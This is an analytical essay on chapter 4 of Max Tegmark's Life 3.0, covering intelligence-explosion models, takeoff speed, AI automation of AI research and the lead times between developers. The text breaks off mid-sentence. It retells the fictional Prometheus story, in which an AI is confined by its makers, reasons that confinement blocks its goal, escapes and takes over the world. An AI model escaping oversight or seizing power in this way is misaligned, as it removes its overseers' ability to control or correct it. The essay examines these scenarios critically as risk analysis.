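# Max Tegmark's Life 3.0 on the intelligence explosion, takeoff speed and the campaign against superintelligence

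## The book and its story of the Omega Team

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a non-fiction book for general readers about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). It opens with a short story in which a small team inside a company builds an AI. The AI rewrites its own software over a weekend, and the team uses it over the following years to take over the world. In chapter 4, Tegmark returns to the story and asks whether anything like it could happen, and how fast.

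Tegmark is a Swedish-born physicist. According to a review of the book in New Left Review, he took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994 with work on the cosmology of the early universe and has taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 2003. The reviewer criticizes him for coming to AI from outside the field and complains that the book has more detail on the structure of the Milky Way than on how machine-learning systems work.

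In the spring of 2014 Tegmark founded a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. About thirty people came to a first meeting at the Tegmarks' house that March. They agreed that the first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream, which many AI researchers then dismissed as scaremongering. In January 2015 the institute brought leading AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, and more than 8,000 people signed the open letter that came out of the meeting. The institute now describes its work as reducing extreme risks from transformative technologies, and has moved from promoting research to campaigning for limits on AI.

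The book's title comes from Tegmark's division of life into three stages. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, evolves both its body ("hardware") and its behaviour ("software"). Humans are Life 2.0, because their bodies evolve but they design much of their software by learning. Life 3.0, which does not yet exist, would design both. Tegmark also names three camps in the debate over AI of this kind. Techno-skeptics think it is centuries away, while digital utopians expect it this century and welcome it. Tegmark places himself in the third camp, the beneficial-AI movement, whose members also think it likely this century but believe a good outcome will take hard work on safety.

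### Definitions, and I. J. Good's argument

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, so a chess program has narrow intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, so a system that outdoes people at programming but cannot follow a conversation does not qualify. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. It might come about through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and so on. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. In chapter 4, a fast takeoff takes days and a slow one takes years or decades.

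The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, made the central argument in 1965. *The Last Invention of Man*, an authorised excerpt in Nautilus that contains the story, includes Good's passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

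Good's argument includes no date for the starting machine and no speed for the redesigns that follow. The reasoning would be the same whether each redesign took an hour or a decade. Good also assumes that a better design is always within reach. In chapter 4 of the book, Tegmark defines "intelligence explosion" more exactly, as growth at a rate proportional to the intelligence already reached, so the speed depends on how long each doubling takes.

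The fictional developers, the Omega Team, accept Good's argument. But while Good's machine surpasses people at everything before the explosion begins, the Omegas bet that excelling at one skill is enough to start it. They focus on making their AI, Prometheus, extraordinary at programming AI systems and let it lag far behind humans in other areas, such as social skills, so it is not yet AGI by Tegmark's definition when the story begins. They reason that if self-improvement gets going, Prometheus will soon be smart enough to teach itself whatever else is useful.

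### The first weekend

The team works inside a company whose other staff earn the money and regard the Omegas as dreamers, decades away from their goal. The Omegas encourage this view because they believe that governments would otherwise shut them down or steal their code. They justify the project much as many physicists justified the Manhattan Project, by arguing that if they do not get there first, someone less idealistic will.

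The Omega Team start Prometheus at 9 a.m. on a Friday, having told their families that they are on a corporate retreat. It runs on its own computer cluster without an internet connection and learns from a local copy of much of the web. At first it is slightly worse than the team at programming AI systems, but it is much faster, getting through thousands of person-years of work while they finish an energy drink. By 10 a.m. it has completed version 2.0, which is slightly better but still below human level. Version 5.0, running by 2 p.m., far exceeds the team's benchmarks, and progress seems to be accelerating.

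By nightfall the team has version 10.0 and turns to making money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing audio or classifying images. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably well. It writes a small special-purpose program for each of these, and the team runs the programs on rented cloud computers under thousands of invented names. Each dollar spent on computing earns more than two dollars. Customers typically pay after about eight hours, so the team doubles its money three times a day, an eightfold increase. The doubling stops at about $1 million a day, because the supply of tasks runs short and larger earnings would attract attention.

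On Sunday morning Prometheus is still a narrow system. It is bad at making films, for instance, because it has not yet learned how. It goes through a few hundred films at about a minute each, along with their reviews, and gets good at predicting how audiences will respond. On Sunday night the Omegas watch its first animated feature, and some of them tear up at the ending. Rendering the film has cost most of that day's million dollars.

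### From a streaming site to a world government

The team opens an entertainment site the following Friday, with three animated series and a cover story about independent producers in low-income regions. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month. After two months the site has overtaken Netflix, and after three it takes in over $100 million a day.

The rest of the story unfolds over months and then years. The team builds data centres through shell companies. It also hires scientists and engineers in several places and gives them research reports written by Prometheus, pretending that colleagues at the other sites wrote them. Within two years these engineers are making the best computer hardware in the world, which the team keeps secret and uses only to upgrade Prometheus. The public sees a technology boom, in which apparently unrelated firms, all controlled by the Omegas, bring out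 new batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots.

Within a year of the launch, the team also has news channels all over the world. They are free, carry no advertising and lose money by design, because the team first wants to win trust. About two years in, the team starts using the channels to persuade. They play down old conflicts between countries, and support grows for a programme of seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, military cuts, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Five of the seven weaken the state, and the team's companies provide the services that governments drop. The team can buy goodwill cheaply because the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of global income.

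Parties that adopt the slogans run candidates Prometheus has selected and win one election after another. The companies' joint Humanitarian Alliance comes to have a far larger budget than all governments combined, and it gradually takes on the role of a world government. Coups and uprisings remove the few dictators who hold out. Tegmark ends the story with a single power running the planet and does not reveal what that power intends to do.

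### Capability in days, power in years

Prometheus goes from below human level at AI programming to far above it in about a day, and in its first week it gives the Omegas a step-by-step plan for a worldwide business empire. Carrying out the plan takes much longer. Tegmark never dates the end of the story, but in chapter 4 he writes that the takeover took "many years". In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a critical review on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson puts the takeover at "the next few months", which is shorter than the book allows.

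Most of the delay is the team's own choice. The Omegas cannot tell how Prometheus' goals will change as it redesigns itself, so they confine it and let out only what they think they understand. Their most promising business plan was computer games, which they expected to earn $10 billion before long. A security specialist on the team talked them out of it because games need full access to the customer's computer, which could give Prometheus a way out. The same worry keeps them out of the rest of the software market. The team also refuses to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly, so every advance in hardware has to wait until human engineers understand it. To preserve secrecy, they cap their piecework earnings and hold back films with lifelike human actors. Tegmark calls the result "a glacial pace by Prometheus' standard", and Hanson likewise attributes the slowness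 to the controllers' caution.

Caution may not explain all of it. Viewers need time to trust a news channel, and elections are held on set dates, so it is hard to see how even a very capable AI could fit that part of the plan into a weekend. A takeoff lasting days would therefore not by itself determine how quickly power changed hands. The weekend's pace also depends on the story giving the team a large stock of computing hardware and no rival with similar technology from the start.

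### How chapter 4 changes the story

Tegmark then supposes that the company's chief executive had secretly held aims like those of Hitler or Stalin. Prometheus could make sense of all the world's electronic communications, whereas existing surveillance programmes were meant only to record them, and it could punish disobedience automatically through devices that everyone had to wear. An automated police force would not refuse to carry out an atrocity, as a human one might, and Tegmark thinks such a state would be virtually impossible to overthrow. A chief executive with no interest in winning elections could also take power sooner, by using new weapons instead of a long political campaign.

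A state might also seize the AI, in which case the founders' intentions, however noble, might matter little. In this version, armed federal agents raid the headquarters without warning, arrest the Omegas for threatening national security and put Prometheus to government use. The agents might be working for a foreign government or a competitor. Tegmark thinks a project of this size would be hard to hide from state surveillance, and that AI may well make hiding it harder.

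In the variant Tegmark develops at greatest length, Prometheus escapes and takes over by itself. He thinks it would probably try to escape, for a reason he takes from Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others. In his example, the Omegas have given Prometheus the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible. Tegmark compares it to the last adult on Earth, locked in a cell by small children who want help but veto anything that looks risky. An adult who shared the children's goal would still try to get out, because the cell slows the work down. The argument requires only that Prometheus have a goal and be able to see what stands in its way, not that it be malicious or conscious. Once free, Prometheus does what the team was afraid to do. It sells computer games, earning $250 million in the first week, and manufactures robots on a large scale. The takeover follows the Omega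 plan "except much faster", though he gives no dates for this version either.

### What Tegmark claims for the story

Tegmark says an AI-powered takeover would require three steps: building AGI, using it to create superintelligence, and using or unleashing the superintelligence to take over the world. He argues only that none of them can be dismissed. No known law of physics forbids machines more intelligent than brains. An AGI could design AI, since that is a cognitive task, and so could improve itself. Humans dominate other animals by outsmarting them, so a superintelligence might dominate humans the same way. He admits that these arguments are "frustratingly vague and unspecific". The Omega story is not a forecast, and he tells readers to take the detailed scenarios with a grain of salt.

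Tegmark chose scenarios from the fastest and most dramatic end of the range, "not because they're necessarily the most likely" but as a precaution. He argues that anyone who cannot show that such an outcome is extremely unlikely needs to understand it well enough to prevent it in time. In chapter 1 he makes a similar case for safety research by comparing it to home insurance, which people sensibly buy against a fire that will probably never happen. By the end of chapter 4 he has not ruled out a fast takeoff, a slow takeoff or no takeoff, and he says that for each scenario he knows at least one well-respected AI researcher who takes it seriously.

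Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias that a 350-page book should have argued in detail that one small team might find a simple, general way to make machines more intelligent, but that he found mostly Tegmark's suspicion that such designs exist. This would be a serious objection to a prediction. It weakens a case for precaution less, but it still matters because precautions are worth taking only if the risk is more than negligible, and Chapter 4 doesn't estimate how likely a fast takeoff is.

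Tegmark reports other people's guesses about when AGI will arrive. In a poll at the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, the median answer to when AGI would be at least 50% likely was 2055, and some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. At a follow-up conference two years later, the median was 2047. The people polled had accepted an invitation to discuss AI's future with an institute that worried about it. Tegmark concluded from the spread of answers that nobody knows. Expected dates have moved much closer since then, and by 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were talking about years rather than decades. Even if AGI arrives early, it would still be unclear how long the step to superintelligence would take.

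## How fast machine intelligence would grow

Tegmark discusses takeoff speed at the end of chapter 4, under the heading "What Will Actually Happen?" He starts from two quantities that Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014). Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

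The guide treats this relation as true by definition, so the speed of growth depends on how the two quantities would change once an AI reached human level. Tegmark thinks it "overwhelmingly likely" that optimization power would then grow rapidly, because the machine itself would become the main source of effort and would contribute more as it became more capable. He is less sure about recalcitrance. Bostrom gives reasons why it might rise or fall around the human level, and Tegmark rules out neither. He says a more capable machine improves faster only if recalcitrance stays fairly constant. Bostrom was bolder and thought a takeoff lasting years or less was likely.

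Bostrom calls the point at which an AI does most of the work of improving itself the crossover. An AI at human level would not automatically have reached it. The guide explains the idea with the example of Google. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company would save 0.05% of its working time and make its next improvement barely any sooner. The feedback becomes strong only once the product reaches the crossover.

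### The growth equation

Let I be the AI's intelligence and R its recalcitrance. Suppose that the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, so that optimization power is cI for some constant c. Bostrom's relation becomes:

dI/dt = cI/R

If R is constant, the solution is I(t) = I₀e^(ct/R), where I₀ is the starting level. Growth is then exponential, with a doubling time of R ln 2/c, or about 0.69R/c. Tegmark calls any growth of this kind an "explosion", and his examples include population and nuclear explosions. Both follow the same equation, but a human population takes decades to double, while the number of neutrons in a bomb doubles in far less than a millionth of a second. An exponential takeoff can therefore be slow or fast, depending on the doubling time.

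Growth is slower than exponential if recalcitrance rises with intelligence, and faster if it falls. Suppose recalcitrance R is proportional to intelligence I raised to a power a. Each doubling then takes 2^a times as long as the one before. With a = 1, an AI that is twice as intelligent is twice as hard to improve. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that four. With a = −1, the doublings take a year, six months, three months and so on, and in this model intelligence becomes infinite after two years.

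In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He also points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in steps, with each system helping to build the next. He calls the length of a step the generation time and proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. With a fixed generation time, growth can still outpace any exponential. Prometheus completes four redesigns in its first five hours, so its generation time is a little over an hour. But Tegmark doesn't specify how much more intelligent each version is, so we can't calculate a doubling time for intelligence from the story.

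Researchers have no agreed scale for measuring machine intelligence, as Ord notes, and the choice of scale affects how fast it appears to grow. If the scores on one test are the squares of the scores on another, the doubling time on the first is half as long. Many researchers therefore track something easier to measure, such as how little computing power an AI needs for a given result. This measures efficiency, which may not grow as fast as intelligence.

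### Eight hours and eight years

The story does give a doubling time for money. The Omegas double theirs every eight hours on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which is growth of about 9% an hour. Tegmark compares this with an ordinary investor, who might be pleased with 9% a year. At that rate, money doubles in about eight years. Both investments grow exponentially and differ only in how long each 9% gain takes.

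A more intelligent Prometheus could earn more in each eight-hour round but could not shorten the round, because eight hours is how long customers take to pay.

Without a ceiling, $1 million growing at this rate would become about $2 trillion in a week. In the story, the shortage of tasks stops the doubling long before that. Ord makes the more general point that growth that looks exponential is often the early part of an S-shaped curve. So for an intelligence explosion, the number of doublings before progress reaches a limit matters as well as the time each one takes.

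### What sets the doubling time in the book

In chapter 4, Tegmark says the doubling time depends mainly on whether the AI needs new software or new hardware. Software might take seconds, minutes or hours to write, while hardware might take months or years to build. Prometheus can improve a long way through software alone because the Omegas had made up for poor software with a vast amount of hardware. Bostrom uses the term hardware overhang for existing computing power that better software could exploit at once. Tegmark adds a content overhang, because Prometheus has the team's copy of the web from the start but can't use most of it until it becomes more intelligent.

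An overhang can speed up growth only once, and developers may use it up before an AI reaches human level. One participant in the reading group asked why a machine that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet by then. This objection has held up well for data, since developers now train language models on much of the web from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that after 2028 new internet data will appear too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress.

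The hardware overhang could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so that computing power could do the work of 20 million researchers, within about a factor of ten either way. The leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes an AI with expert-level research ability that costs no more to run than today's systems.

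Cost is the book's other condition. Tegmark imagines a first AGI that costs $1 million for every hour of human-level work. It would make headlines, but it would not improve itself, because human programmers could do that work for much less. They gradually cut the AI's cost to $1 an hour, far less than their own pay. The company can then lay them off and spend the money on computing time, which cuts costs further and starts the explosion.

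In this example, people have to reduce the cost a millionfold before the explosion starts. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the reduction would take six years. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, so it would take between two and just over six years.

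Tegmark's AGI can do everything at first and becomes cheap later, but actual systems have become cheap before they can do everything. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues reported in "TheoPhysEval" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had correctly answered 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics for under $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. For work of this kind, AI is already far below the cost threshold. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. The limited range of tasks AI can do now seems a bigger obstacle to self-improvement than its price.

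Tegmark contrasts a takeoff lasting days with one lasting years or decades, which leaves out months. Bostrom calls a takeoff of months or years a "moderate takeoff". Several recent scenarios describe takeoffs that last months. In AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in less than a year. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as one that compresses years of progress into months or less.

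### Progress through software alone

Forethought's paper supports Tegmark's premise that optimization power would rise quickly. Forethought estimates that the research effort AI could supply is growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running models falls tenfold and the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If the trend continued until AI matched human researchers, total research effort would then grow far faster than it does now. Growing 25-fold a year means doubling about every two and a half months, but this is growth in the quantity of AI labour, and some of it comes from new hardware.

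Because hardware takes so long to build, researchers have asked whether better software could sustain an intelligence explosion with a fixed amount of computing power. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this was plausible once AI had taken over AI research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden extended that work by modelling the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software.

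Their standard is stricter than Tegmark's. He counts steady exponential growth as an explosion, whereas they look for progress that keeps accelerating, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The key quantity is the return to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as:

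dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

Here E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more labour, so Chan and colleagues make E proportional to A. The growth rate then rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, the growth rate gradually falls.

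Chan and colleagues, who include Eth, Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates, which are based on the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks, and the doubling time is around two weeks. Under these assumptions, the takeoff would be much slower than the Omegas' weekend but would still give governments little time to respond.

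These estimates are uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. The data also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some apparent gains from software may have come from hardware. But most estimates leave out developers' improvements to a model after its initial training, which would raise r. λ is also surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Most models of this type assume a λ of at most 1, since researchers duplicate each other's work. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same r would lengthen the 17 months to about 23.

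Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring AI research ability with a single number. Models that do this imply that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough, because very efficient AI that could do only some of the tasks would still have to wait for people to do the rest, while AI that could do nearly every task inefficiently would spread its computing power too thinly.

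Tadepalli's central estimates are a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that allow for the uncertainty in the data. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, so the 49% applies only if that need does not slow progress.

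### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. According to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If experiments limit the pace of research, making AI more intelligent would not increase optimization power proportionally. In the extreme case, a constant replaces cI in the growth equation, and intelligence grows linearly even if recalcitrance never rises.

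In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour could replace computing power. In their first model the two were strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could happen even with limited hardware. Their second model accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as the largest models grow. In that model, labour could hardly replace computing power, so extra AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. They had limited data on wages and computing power, and treat the result as a first estimate.

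Chan and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small experiments, and AI might improve those predictions. But some improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of training than with a little. If many discoveries are like this, better algorithms would eventually need more hardware to be useful.

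Time is a separate constraint, because a large training run can take three months or more. An AI that needed such a run for every new version could not match Prometheus, which redesigns itself in an hour. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but it is unclear how much either approach can help.

### AI's part in AI research today

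In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% or less early in the year. Work counted as led by Claude if Claude completed it with only high-level human supervision. Claude's share of Anthropic's code also rose, from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In a securities filing in October, the company reported over 90% for September.

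These figures show who does the work, and none is a doubling time for intelligence. A share cannot exceed 100%, so Claude's 26% could double only once more. The work that remains with people also limits the gain. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Writing more code also does not speed up research by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in the lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. The physics calculations show accuracy and price at a single date, so they give no growth rate.

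Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, come closer to measuring growth in machine intelligence. METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months, and Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about three months. But an AI that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as intelligent. AI companies also added staff and chips throughout this period, so the trend doesn't show how fast AI would improve itself.

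Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the feedback directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. On their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without extra people or hardware if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, and spreading the reported fourfold gain over those points gives about 9% each. They conclude that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. This is compatible with Tadepalli's 49%, which concerns whether an explosion would eventually occur if recent trends continued.

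Even if progress passed the 15% threshold, it might accelerate only in some areas. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster, and less with finding new approaches to learning. Some of the easier gains are also limited. For example, if a program already runs at half its maximum speed, even a superintelligence could at most double its speed.

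## Whether one group would pull ahead of all others

Every takeover scenario in chapter 4 combines a fast takeoff with a unipolar outcome, in which one entity controls the Earth. Tegmark says that well-known researchers disagree about whether either is likely. But he thinks a fast takeoff would make a single winner more likely, a link he credits to Nick Bostrom and others. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage before anyone else can copy the technology, whereas other companies have ample time to catch up if the breakthroughs are small and far apart and the takeoff lasts decades.

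The argument depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. A team one week ahead of its rivals would complete a weekend takeoff before they began theirs, but a week's lead would make almost no difference in a takeoff lasting 20 years. Tegmark makes a weaker claim in the body of the chapter, where he says that a fast takeoff "can facilitate" a unipolar outcome, than in the closing summary, where he calls a single world power the likely result of a rapid explosion. He says only that a balance among many powers "may be more likely" with a slow takeoff.

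### Competition and the Omegas' profits

Tegmark supports the link with an argument about prices. The Omegas' piecework was so profitable only because nobody else had software that could do the work. A competitor with similar software could undercut them and still make a profit, and the two would keep cutting prices until they earned almost nothing above their costs. If each eight-hour round brought in 1% instead of 100%, $1,000 would grow to about $1,030 in a day rather than $8,000. The team's other businesses also depended on a monopoly. Tegmark thinks it is hard to double money even once a year when rivals sell similar products for almost nothing.

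AI companies now face this kind of competition. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two leading developers, that Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same list price for their top models. Their best public models are tied at about 174 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Yet Anthropic's revenue is running at $81 billion a year, and OpenAI's is heading for about $70 billion. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's figure at over $65 billion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* If both estimates are right, Anthropic's revenue grew by up to a quarter in three months, and at that pace it would double in about ten months.

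Anthropic achieved this growth even though, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, rivals such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming tasks. Both are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Scarcity may explain why prices have not collapsed. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the computing power available to supply it, so sellers have little reason to cut prices to almost nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI also have large costs to set against their revenue, and neither has anything like the Omegas' rate of return. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion.

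### Hierarchies and the speed of signals

Tegmark also looks for clues in the history of life. He finds power spread among many entities but arranged in hierarchies. Cells merged into organisms and gave up some of their power to a brain. People formed tribes, companies and nations, and some nations have handed powers to the European Union. Better transport and communication made each larger unit possible. Nervous systems, for example, allowed large animals, and language allowed villages. If the trend continued, superintelligence would add further levels, eventually reaching across the planet and beyond.

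Tegmark explains why such arrangements last using the idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Cooperation is an equilibrium if cheating leaves the cheater worse off. A group may therefore benefit from giving a higher authority the power to punish cheats, as people do with governments. The immune system plays a similar role for cells, killing those that turn cancerous. Cooperation must also be an equilibrium between the authority and those under it, because citizens who get too little in return for obeying a government may overthrow it.

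The same world can have many equilibria. Tegmark thinks a single world government would probably be stable even with present technology if everyone shared a language, culture, values and level of prosperity, and nations had police but no armies. But people today might be unable or unwilling to switch to it from the current equilibrium of competing states and corporations. The theory can therefore be used to identify arrangements that could last, but not to predict which will come about. In chapter 5, Tegmark leans towards expecting a single power. He asks why a balance among several superintelligences should hold for millennia, when they might merge or the smartest might take over.

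The speed of light makes central control harder. A message takes about 0.1 seconds to cross the Earth and come back, roughly the timescale of human thought. In that time, a machine performing a billion steps a second completes 100 million steps. A person taking 0.1 seconds per step would need about four months to do as many. A small, fast AI would face the equivalent of that delay every time it had to ask a planet-wide AI for permission. Tegmark compares this to asking permission for trivial decisions by transatlantic letter in the age of Columbus.

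But slow communication is more of an obstacle to detailed supervision than to control. Spain governed colonies in the Americas for some three centuries by sailing ship, leaving daily decisions to local officials. A global AI could delegate in the same way if its local parts kept its goals. Tegmark has Prometheus plan, before it escapes, how to keep its modules from revolting. He also notes that some technologies, such as surveillance, strengthen those at the top of a hierarchy, while others, such as cryptography, strengthen individuals. He concludes that "we clearly don't know the answer yet" to the question of who would control a superintelligent future.

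### Hanson's objection

In his review on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson accepts that a team could stay ahead if it found a fast enough way to grow, but he objects that this "says little about how likely is that premise". As he understands it, the premise is that one small team finds a simple, general design and keeps it secret. The design would first make a computer better at improving its own intelligence in the abstract. The computer could then learn any particular skill from modest amounts of data and hardware.

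Hanson finds this unlike anything in past experience. People mostly learn specific skills and are bad at transferring them, as when students struggle with an exam question that differs slightly from what they heard in a lecture a month earlier. The nearest precedent he can think of is when humans acquired general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, and even then they took roughly a million years to take over the world. Technology has mostly improved gradually, and leading teams have usually had only modest leads, whereas in the Omega story no other team on Earth comes close.

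Hanson finds little in the book to set against this record except Tegmark's suspicions that such a design exists and that a world with several AIs would tend to become a world with one. He sees no reason to put much weight on either suspicion, and adds that a slow historical trend towards coordination hardly implies that one AI will quickly arise and take over.

Hanson's review is unfair to the book in places. He says Prometheus learns its piecework without vast amounts of hardware, but Tegmark gives the Omegas plenty of hardware. He also treats the story as what Tegmark expects, although Tegmark leaves the speed and outcome open. Neither correction explains why only one team would have the design, which is Hanson's main question.

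Developments since 2017 support Tegmark's view that a general design exists over Hanson's picture of technology built up skill by skill. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence produced by one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He tracks this process with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next. Parekh explains that as perplexity fell, OpenAI's models learned to hold fluent conversations, then to write useful code, and more recently to do expert cybersecurity work and new mathematics. Nobody knew in advance when each ability would appear.

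Hanson was right, however, about what such a design would need and how far it would spread. The models learn from enormous amounts of data, not the modest amounts he thought the story required. Capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. Tegmark granted that a much smaller project would be hard to hide from governments. The basic method isn't secret, and companies in several countries use it. OpenAI published its internal perplexity measurements in November 2026, though Pachocki acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. So far, a general method has not given any one team a lasting monopoly.

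### The gaps between developers in late 2026

According to Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 had the longest lead of recent years, holding first place for about a year after its release. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, which lasted a little over three months.

A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, Google took first place from OpenAI on 18 November 2025 and lost it back to OpenAI on 11 December. OpenAI held it for six months with four successive models, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's margin was less than one point, well within the uncertainty of the scores. On a separate index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second on 4 September, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI, and Google.

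Open-weight models are a few months behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.

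The lag can be longer for particular skills. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These comparisons cover only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI's perplexity figures give some idea of the gap between its public and private models. Parekh reads GPT-6 Astra's score as about 0.78 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale, and that of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as about 0.76. An unreleased model is at about 0.73, so the step from OpenAI's best public model to its private one is larger than the step between the two public models.

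OpenAI's lead could still be small, because its competitors may have unreleased models too. Perplexity can't show how large the lead is, since each company measures it on its own data. Prometheus would also have been absent from public rankings, because the Omegas never released it. Public models are close in ability, which is evidence against a large lead but doesn't rule one out.

### What a lead of three months is worth

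Suppose that a rival follows the same path as the leader but is always L days behind, and that both double their capability every D days. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the rival. With Raschka's 93 days, the ratio depends heavily on the doubling time:

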